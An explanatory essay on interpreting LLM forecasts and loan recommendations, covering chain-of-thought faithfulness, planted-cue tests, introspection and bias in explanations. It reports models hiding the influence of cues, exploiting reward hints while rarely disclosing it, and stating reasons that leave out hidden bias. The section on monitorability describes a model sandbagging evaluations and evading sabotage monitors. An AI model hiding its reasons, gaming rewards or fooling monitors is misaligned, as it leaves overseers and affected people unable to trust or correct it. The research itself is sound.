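# Explaining the forecasts and recommendations of large language models, and finding the training-data bias in them

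## What a language model computes, and what it would mean to explain it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one fragment at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Besides conversation, people use them to estimate the chance that something will happen, rank products, sort job applications and advise on credit. For these tasks, the output resembles that of an expert or a purpose-built statistical model, with a number or a verdict and reasons for it. Explaining the output means giving an account of how the program arrived at it. The lack of any such account that a person could understand is usually called opacity.

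Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a bank pastes a loan application into a model and asks for a recommendation. The application gives the applicant's name, postcode, income, existing debt, years in the current job and two missed card payments. The model writes "decline" and a short paragraph of reasons, and the applicant wants to know why it recommended declining the loan. In the second, an analyst asks whether the central bank will cut its interest rate before the end of June. The model answers "70% likely", and the analyst wants to know whether to treat that any differently from 60%.

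### From prompt to answer

A preliminary step splits the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model that Google publishes for anyone to download, has about sixty layers and 27 billion weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular prompt are called activations, and they change from one loan file to the next while the weights stay the same.

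Nearly all current language models share a design, the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, always from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the activations at "payments" can take up the "missed" that stands before it. A block of simpler arithmetic, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the activations at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the activations after layer $\ell$ as

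$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ stands for the lists of numbers that replaced the tokens and each term in the sum for what one part of layer $k$ added. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed, although every contribution also depends on the ones before it.

At the last position a final step converts the total into a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

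$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The operator chooses the temperature, $T$. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

Suppose the model has only two possible next tokens for the loan file, "decline" with a score of 2 and "approve" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "decline" has a probability of 0.73, so a bank that submitted the same file a hundred times would get about 27 approvals. At a temperature of 0.5 it would get about 12, and as the temperature approaches zero it would get none. The 0.73 is the probability that the next token is "decline", not an estimate of the risk that the applicant will default.

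Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. They generate both one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The reasoning therefore affects the answer, and because every token is sampled, two runs on the same input can diverge early and end differently. The chain of thought is still an unreliable guide to the factors that decided the answer.

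### Where "70% likely" comes from

A traditional credit scorecard adds fixed points for income, debt and so on, and anyone who has the card can redo the sum. A language model has no equivalent of the card and no separate forecasting module. It generates the reply "70% likely" as tokens, just as it generates any other text. The 70% stated in the reply is easily confused with the probability the model gave to the token "70". That probability might be 0.4, with "65" and "75" sharing most of the rest.

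Researchers collect both kinds of number. In one set-up in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the model answers a question, a follow-up message asks for the probability that the answer is right, and a small program searches the reply for a figure between 0 and 1. If it finds none, the reply drops out of the results. The other set-up shows the model a proposed answer, asks for a single word, True or False, and computes a confidence from the next-token probabilities:

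$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

With 0.48 on True and 0.12 on False the confidence is 0.8, whatever figure the same model would have written out on request.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper in favour of a rival kind of model, argues that training on text teaches a model how people express confidence, but not how often people who sound that confident are right. Experiments on the inside of models count against the strong version of this claim. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. They found a signal in the activations at the line break after the answer. When they copied those activations from a low-confidence question into the run for a high-confidence one,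 the stated confidence fell, though the question and answer stayed the same. Because information moves only forward through the text, the later request for a rating could not have influenced the signal. The activations at that point accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures of the answer's token probabilities combined.

The model thus produces a stated confidence through the same final step as every other token, but the confidence still draws on some internal evaluation of the answer. That evaluation is only moderately good. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the stated confidence ranked the correct one higher about 71% of the time, and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did slightly better, at 75%. It is also unclear how far these results apply to the interest-rate question, because the percentage there is the answer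 itself, whereas in the experiment it rated an answer already written, and because the model cannot recall the outcome of an event that has not happened.

### How training sets the weights

The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, a program runs the model over passages from a very large corpus and compares its next-token probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, so the penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this across the corpus. Nobody writes in a rule about lending, but the corpus contains loan guides, court cases, complaints about banks and newspaper predictions. Any regularity in them that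 helps to predict the next token can affect the weights, including a past habit among lenders of refusing certain kinds of people.

Post-training further adjusts the same weights so that the model answers a question rather than continuing the text with more questions, as it might have before. Developers supply examples of good answers. They also have people or other models rate the model's answers, and reinforce the highly rated ones. In mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result, they reinforce answers that pass the check. Post-training affects whether the model gives a number at all and how cautious its loan advice sounds. A tendency in the finished model may come from the corpus or from the raters' preferences, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

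When training ends, the developers have every weight, but they still cannot tell from the weights what the model has learned. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Why the weights are not an explanation

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 different ways. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well. However many rules a Go player knows, the remaining ones still account for much of the skill. A few screens of code are enough to train a network that plays Go well, and teachers explain that code to students every year. They can also show students every weight in the trained network, but still can't explain why it plays one move rather than another.

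The quantities are even larger for a language model. Gemma 3 27B performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a loan recommendation of 200 tokens takes more than five trillion multiplications. Anyone who has the weights could print all of these calculations, but the applicant could do nothing with the printout, even though it would be complete and exact.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question that makes a puzzling observation expected. An explanation must also be much shorter than the facts it covers and allow a person to predict new ones. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is short but doesn't help anyone understand its contents. The paper also separates an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that also matches its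 internal steps. In the loan case, the rule "decline anyone with two missed payments" might agree with the model's verdict on every file in the bank's archive. If the model actually responds to the postcode, and missed payments in that archive happen to cluster in the same postcodes, the rule predicts those verdicts correctly but gives the wrong reason for them. It will fail on the first applicant who has missed payments and lives somewhere else. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output and no others.

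Researchers do not know whether every output has a short and faithful explanation. Lillicrap and Kording were doubtful, because so much of what a capable network stores is detail about a complicated world, which does not compress. Networks also seem to store more concepts than their activations have dimensions by letting the patterns overlap, so few individual activation values have a single meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the procedures by which networks generalise, and concede that the search for internal explanations cannot succeed if this is false. The disagreement is sharpest for a model as a whole. A verdict on one file may well depend on a handful of factors, even if nobody could ever summarise the model that produced it.

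### Three questions in one "why"

The applicant who asks why may want to know which parts of the file mattered, which internal steps led to "decline", or what in the training produced the tendency. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities formed around these questions but use much the same techniques. The simplest is to change something and see whether the output changes.

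For the input, this means deleting a line of the file and running the model again. Deleting one line at a time can miss lines that matter. Suppose a model declines any applicant who has either missed payments or high debt, and the file shows both. Deleting either line alone changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging the effect of adding an item over all possible combinations of the others. Here, adding missed payments changes the decision when high debt is absent but not when it is present, so missed payments get a score of one half, and high debt gets the other half. The method requires much more computation as the file grows, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional item.

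A researcher can change the activations of one component inside the model and check whether the output changes from "decline" to "approve". Such a test might show that the two missed payments first activated a pattern representing unreliability in general, and that this pattern raised the score of "decline". Deleting lines from the file could not have shown that intermediate step.

The corresponding experiment for the training data is to remove one document from the corpus, retrain the model from scratch and compare the verdicts. Repeating this for every document in a large language model's corpus is too expensive, so researchers use estimates. Barez and colleagues note that most methods of this kind attribute the behaviour entirely to the data and ignore the internal computation.

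A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The analyst may establish that a news report pasted into the prompt raised the forecast from 55% to 70% without knowing whether the model weighed the report against past rate decisions or just copied a figure from it. Which answer a person needs depends on their purpose. An applicant who wants to apply again needs to know what to change in the file, while a regulator who suspects an inherited prejudice would find it more useful to know where the prejudice came from.

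### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Some of the obstacles are not mathematical. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms that writers had tended to treat as one: deliberate secrecy, a lack of expertise among the people affected, and a mismatch between what the algorithm computes and how people reason.

The developer may choose to keep the weights and training data secret, and the bank may choose to do the same with its prompt. Such secrecy is usually defended by citing trade secrets and the fear that applicants would game a system they understood. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that these concerns can be a cover for self-serving conduct by the decision-maker, whom outsiders cannot monitor. They propose varying the disclosure, for example by releasing material in stages or only to certain audiences,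 and argue that much less secrecy is then justified than people commonly assume.

Even if the bank published everything, most applicants would lack the expertise to read the code, but an adviser or an independent auditor could read it for them.

Complexity is also an obstacle for auditors. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, calls a process opaque to the person responsible for it if that person cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. By this standard, he argues, language models are opaque to their engineers as well as to their users, as a good deal of human expertise is to the people who rely on it. His main worry is that failures will be hard to learn from, because language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison leaves out an advantage that Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress. Anyone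 who has the weights can measure every activation exactly, repeat the computation and intervene at any point in it, whereas crash investigators cannot repeat the crash. But a bank that rents its model over the internet does not have the weights, so the developer's secrecy keeps it from using the best methods for dealing with the complexity.

### What "bias" means

In most tests of language models, a bias is a systematic shift in outputs caused by an attribute of the input or by its wording. If the bank changes only the postcode, runs the file many times and finds that the share of "decline" answers changes, the model has a bias with respect to postcode. This does not establish that the model is wrong or that anyone has been treated unfairly. In statistics, an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ is biased if it is too high or too low on average, so that $E[\hat{p}] - p$ differs from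 zero. In everyday speech, bias means unfair treatment, which is a judgement about which differences ought to count. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* partly separates these meanings by proposing that strong disparities between social groups and lopsided decision errors each create a presumption in favour of more disclosure.

A model's use of the postcode can be biased in one sense and not in another. Suppose that among applicants with otherwise identical files, 90% repay in one district and 80% in another, where a large employer has closed. A model that estimates 90% and 80% shows a shift of ten points and no statistical error. Many people would still think it unfair to hold the neighbours' record against an applicant who pays on time, especially if the two districts differ in ethnic make-up. If the bank removes the postcode and the model then gives everyone 85%, the shift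 disappears, but the estimates are five points too low in one district and five too high in the other. A forecast can also be wrong without being unfair to anyone. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of a rate cut by June and, when the analyst rephrases the question, a 45% chance of no cut by June. The change in wording has changed the answer, and at least one of the two figures is wrong because they add up to 115%.

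## Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to investigate a recommendation is to ask the model for its reasons. A bank that rents its model over the internet can do this without the weights, and an applicant can read the reply without technical knowledge. The bank can ask after the verdict, or it can instruct the model to reason in writing first and treat that chain of thought as the explanation. Many researchers also treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an Oxford paper that argues against the practice, found that about a quarter of the research papers it examined present chain of thought as a way of making a model interpretable. In medicine, 16 out of 42 papers did.

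### Why a stated reason is only evidence

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that when a model is asked to explain an answer, it generates the explanation with the same next-token procedure it used for the answer. It does not look anything up in its weights or in a log of the earlier computation. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and appeared in legal databases.

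Sarkar also makes the stronger claim that an explanation cannot reflect the computation if the model has no access to information about it. But the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which copied activations changed the stated confidence, indicates that a model has some access to its earlier computation. Only experiments can settle whether it uses that access when it explains a loan verdict.

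Ordinary training doesn't require a model's explanation to match the computation that produced its answer. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the explanations people write, raters reward explanations that seem good to them without seeing the computation, and automatic checks usually cover only the result. Developers who want faithful explanations have to add an objective that rewards faithfulness. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one in which the model decides the same case with and without an inserted factor, and is rewarded for mentioning it in the explanation if and only if the factor changed the decision.

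A model can also write reasons for a decision that it never made. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models cases from hiring, medicine, credit and law with the outcome already decided, and asked them only to justify it. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite outcome in the same cases. They answered 396 of these 400 requests, and the other four failed for technical reasons. A convincing justification for "decline" is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdict, because the model could probably have justified "approve" convincingly too.

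If the bank asks for the verdict and the reasons together, the request for reasons is part of the prompt, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such explanations, warns that it may influence the decision. The bank would then have an explanation of a slightly different decision from the one it would have received without asking for reasons.

### Omitted factors and false reasons

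*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An explanation is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not.

They illustrate incompleteness with an example from earlier work by Matton and colleagues on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The model had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, each with a short list of good qualities. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Gender had clearly influenced the choice, but none of the explanations gave it as a reason. Most cited skills, and many cited age. After the swap, one explanation listed the older candidate's life experience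 as a possible advantage.

In the loan case, an explanation that cites two missed payments is unsound if the model would have declined the application without them, and incomplete if the postcode also mattered. The bank can check for unsoundness fairly easily, because the explanation lists the factors to test. It can delete the missed payments, run the application many times and see whether the model declines it less often. Incompleteness is harder to find, since the bank has to guess which unmentioned details to change.

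Luo and colleagues count a factor as mentioned only if the explanation describes it as having some influence on the answer. A chain of thought that begins by copying out the whole file contains the postcode, but does not give it as a reason.

### The planted-cue test

Researchers avoid this guessing by planting the influence themselves. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct options. The models' answers shifted towards the planted suggestion, and their written reasoning justified those answers without mentioning it. In another part of the work, the models answered ambiguous questions about two people who differed in one demographic attribute. A social stereotype influenced the answers, and the reasoning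 again did not mention it.

Young's own version of the test shows how it works. The model first answers a multiple-choice question with four options. It then answers the same question with a cue that points to one of the three wrong options, for instance a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the answer changes, and changes to the option in the cue, Young counts the cue as having influenced the model. A second model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The disclosure rate is

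$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning credits the cue}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, applied the test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length before answering, which write far more than earlier models. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the cue were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so a long chain of thought is not a sign that the model has disclosed the cue. Anthropic also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

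Young ran the test on twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue, and found 10,276 answers that a cue had influenced. The share of these answers that disclosed the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the cue 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate that Anthropic had reported for it. Young suggests that the rate was higher because his cues were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and his judge had a looser standard for disclosure. A disclosure rate depends on the details of the test as well as on the model.

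The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. Young graded the answers twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with a keyword search followed by a vote of three other models on the unclear cases.

| What the cue offered | Disclosure, single judge | Disclosure, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
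| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any phrase like "the professor believes", while the single judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor. Much of the 43-point gap for expert opinion probably comes from reasoning that repeats the cue without saying that it influenced the answer. The low rates in the first two rows are worrying for anyone who uses a model for advice, because ordinary prompts often contain a respected person's opinion or a reminder of an earlier answer, but rarely a stolen answer key.

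References to the cue appear more often in the chain of thought than in the final answer, but many services hide the chain of thought or show only a summary of it. Using a simple keyword count, Young found such references in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same asymmetry and found hardly any cases where only the final answer referred to the cue. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a simpler reading is that final answers are summaries and leave out most of what came before. Either way, an applicant who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn of the cue's influence than an auditor who can also read the chain of thought.

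The test can also count chance changes in the model's answer as effects of the cue. Suppose a model chooses option C in 30% of runs without a cue and in 45% of runs with one. If a researcher does one run of each kind, the answer will change to C about 32% of the time (0.70 × 0.45). If the cue made no difference, the answer would still change to C 21% of the time (0.70 × 0.30). About two thirds of the "influenced" answers could therefore be due to chance, and in those the model had nothing to disclose. Anthropic's study included a correction for this. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) deals with it more directly by running three small models 200 or 500 times on each question, with and without the cue, and comparing frequencies instead of single answers.

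Finally, planted cues are artificial, so the rate for a professor's opinion may be a poor guide to the rate for a postcode. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this point, and cites work by Arcuschin and others that found unfaithful reasoning without any cue. A model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments cannot be how the model compares the two quantities.

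### When the model needs the written steps

The strongest reason for optimism is that, on a hard enough problem, the text a model writes contains part of the computation, and a reader can follow at least that part. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before it produces a token. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, explains that some problems need more consecutive steps as they get longer, and that a model of fixed depth cannot solve them in one pass. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back and continue from there.

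Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Google's Gemini models by making the cue hard to use. A simple cue states the answer. A complex cue might number the letters from A = 0 and say that the answer is (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing X + D by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the answer is C. The models often chose the option in the simple cue without mentioning the cue. They chose the option in the complex cue hardly more often than they did with no cue, and when they did use the complex cue, they wrote out the calculation.

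Dhoot repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). With a simple cue, every model chose the planted answer without disclosing the cue more often than it chose that answer when there was no cue. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5, so the problem persists in newer and more capable models. With the complex cue, the largest difference was 5 points. Dhoot adds that the models may have ignored the complex cue because they could not decode it silently or were just less likely to use it, and that the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

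Models also differ in which tasks they need written steps for. When Dhoot made the models answer immediately, most could not find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could. (The task is easier than it looks, since only the last two digits of each number matter.) Even on tasks that a model could do without written steps, it usually wrote out its use of the cue, and the rate of undisclosed use stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. This is encouraging for now, but models write out unneeded steps from habit, and Dhoot warns that the habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

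METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reached similar results with older models and a larger test. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written steps to understand the clue, METR found only three in which the model may have left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

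METR's standard was looser than the usual one, though. In its example, a model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then works through the rest of the clue correctly. METR counts this as faithful in this looser sense because all the steps are there. This standard is good enough for detecting that a model has used a clue. Another model, shown the problem and the response but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used one and cleared 96.2% of those that had not. But the dream would be a false explanation for an applicant who wants to know where a reason came from.

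The argument also depends on developers continuing to build models that have to write out their steps legibly. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and infers that evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning,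 as the argument from necessity would predict.

Models could come to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra had alarmed several AI safety experts. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can perform more consecutive steps before producing each token. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think that Astra's own reasoning was harder to monitor.

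The model's written reasoning may be of limited help to the loan applicant, because it can leave out something that affected the decision. The model may need written steps to work out the applicant's debt as a share of income, but the postcode can tip a borderline case without any. A small influence can enter through a single word, if the model calls the same debt "manageable" in one file and "concerning" in another, and everything after that word may follow logically. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that a model may depend on its chain of thought and still use other processes that do not appear in it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that a sentence about a loan applicant's religion could reverse the decision while the stated reasons concerned only debt and creditworthiness. Forecasts may have the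 same problem, if a change in the prompt changes the probability but not the stated reasoning.

The argument may also not apply well to advice. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reviewed published results and found that written reasoning substantially improves answers only in mathematics, logic and similar tasks, and does little for softer judgements, such as those that rely on common sense. Those results predate today's reasoning models, but if they still hold, a loan recommendation is mostly the kind of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

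### Whether a model can report its own internal states

The tests above compare an explanation with behaviour. A more direct test is to put a known state into the model and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers added the activation pattern that represents a concept to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Sometimes it did, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models tested. The paper calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

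Other evidence is also mixed. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models learned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They predicted it better than other models did, which suggests that they used information an outside observer lacks. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched the probabilities it gave to those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

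A correct report does not prove introspection either. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) relays Morris and Plunkett's objection that a model can describe an internal state accurately without the state having caused the description. For example, if every lending guide in its training data recommends giving weight to income, a model might say that it does so for that reason alone, and happen to be right. A model may also be repeating stock descriptions from its training data when its account of its arithmetic differs from the steps it uses internally.

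Training can make a model's reports of its reasons more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o chose between products on behalf of imagined people. For example, it chose which of two cereals the fictional convict Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers used 100 choices for each person to calculate how much weight the model had given each attribute, then asked it to state those weights. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.46. It rose to 0.71 after they trained the model to state the correct weights for other choices. The stated weights then explained about half of the variation in the actual weights, up from about a fifth. A bank could not rely on such a report for an individual decision, but could reasonably use it to decide what to test.

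One can also ignore the question of introspection and ask whether explanations are useful for predicting what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a second model a question and the first model's answer, and had it predict the first model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removes:

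$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third. Every model in the study had a positive gain, between 11% and 36.5%, so explanations contain information about how a model decides. But an explanation can help predict a model's answers without giving the true cause, just as the rule about two missed payments could predict the verdicts in the bank's archive for the wrong reason. When Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to questions on which a planted cue had changed the answer, the gain was −8% for one model and −19% for the other. The −8% could be due to chance, but the −19% indicates that the explanations made the predictions worse.

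When an applicant wants to know what to change, asking the model for the smallest change to the file that would turn "decline" into "approve" is more useful than asking it why it declined. The bank doesn't have to trust the answer, because it can make the change and run the file again to see whether the decision flips. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of proposed changes that worked. A successful change shows one way to get a different decision, but it doesn't rule out that a different postcode would also have changed it.

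### Different explanations for different people

Models can give two applicants the same verdict but quite different explanations for it. Veldanda's experiment was designed to measure these differences by having models justify an outcome stated in the prompt. He wrote 80 case descriptions and varied only the name or another sign of gender, race, age or religion. Because the outcome was fixed, only the explanations could differ. He compared their length, number of separate reasons, tone, hedging and reading level, among other things.

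The explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average and by 13.5 in the median pair, so a minority of pairs differed a great deal. Veldanda reports highly significant differences on all eight of his measures. This result is weaker than it sounds, because he tested whether the absolute difference exceeds zero, and it does whenever changing the name alters the measured text at all. Two names from the same group might well have produced significant differences too. One model, Qwen3 32B, sometimes gave one person fewer than ten words and another several paragraphs. These very large differences may also have a technical cause. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens and removed the chain of thought before measuring, so some explanations may have been cut short.

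The comparisons that show which group scored higher are more informative. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained more separate reasons, but did not differ in tone. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christians, although this result rests on only eight case descriptions. No measure differed significantly between racial minorities and white people in these comparisons. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. The study therefore gives some evidence that the quality of an explanation can depend on who receives it, but no evidence of a general pattern against minorities.

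Veldanda also tried instructing the two models with the largest differences either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everybody equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging or reading level. He suspects that the cause lies in the weights rather than in how the models follow instructions, but his data cannot confirm this.

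### Changing the answer to fit the explanation

A bank cannot easily get the model to disclose every influence on its verdict, so Luo and colleagues propose removing the undisclosed ones. Their method needs no access to the weights. The bank sends the loan file to the model and receives a verdict with an explanation. A second model lists the pieces of information in the file and deletes those that the explanation does not cite as a reason. The bank then submits the shortened file in a new conversation, so that the model cannot see the original, and uses the new verdict and explanation. If the first explanation cited only income and missed payments, the postcode is deleted and cannot influence the second verdict.

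The first test used multiple-choice questions with a planted cue. Without the removal method, Qwen3.5-9B disclosed the cue in 22.5% of the cases where the cue changed its answer, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 12%. When the models were instructed to ignore the user's opinion, these rates fell to 2% and zero in the cases where the cue still changed the answer. With the removal method the rate is 100%, but this is not independent evidence that the method works, because it deletes every undisclosed cue.

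A better measure is the correlation between how much each piece of information affects the answer and how often the explanation cites it as a reason. This correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The gains were smaller on questions designed to elicit social stereotypes, which are closer to decisions about people. On those questions, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma, but it was already above 0.7 for two Qwen models and barely changed for one of them. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in every case. The number of influential pieces of information that went uncited fell from twelve to six for the larger Qwen model. It did not fall for the smaller one, because that model cited different things each time it answered the same question, so the method deleted different things too.

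The method does nothing about false reasons, since a factor cited in the explanation stays in the file whether or not it had any effect. It also treats the pieces of information as independent. If the second model deletes the postcode but leaves in the name of the local employer, much of the same information remains. And if the first explanation omits the applicant's income, the method removes a fact that should count. A bank could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which items must stay. The method is less useful to an applicant whom the bank has already refused, because the new explanation applies only to the second decision.

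## Reading the computation inside the model

A bank that has the model's weights can record the activations while the model reads the loan file and look for whatever led to "decline", instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. Researchers call this approach mechanistic interpretability. The first obstacle is that activations are only numbers, and nobody knows in advance which numbers or combinations of numbers correspond to anything a person would recognise.

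### Why single neurons explain so little

The obvious place to start is the neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP block. Some neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe early work on text-processing networks that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Many others respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a polysemantic neuron were active on the loan file, the bank could not tell from its value what the model had detected.

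A likely cause is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts. Each concept has its own combination of neurons, which researchers call a feature.

Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this works. Let A stand for missed payments, B for a cooking recipe and C for computer code. If we plot the two activations as a point on a sheet of paper, each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre, and the three arrows point 120 degrees apart:

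$$d_A = (1,\ 0), \quad d_B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

When several features are present, the network adds their arrows. A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that feature's arrow and adding the products. When missed payments is the only feature present, the readout for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the readout for B is 1 × (−½) + 0 × 0.87 = −½.

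| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

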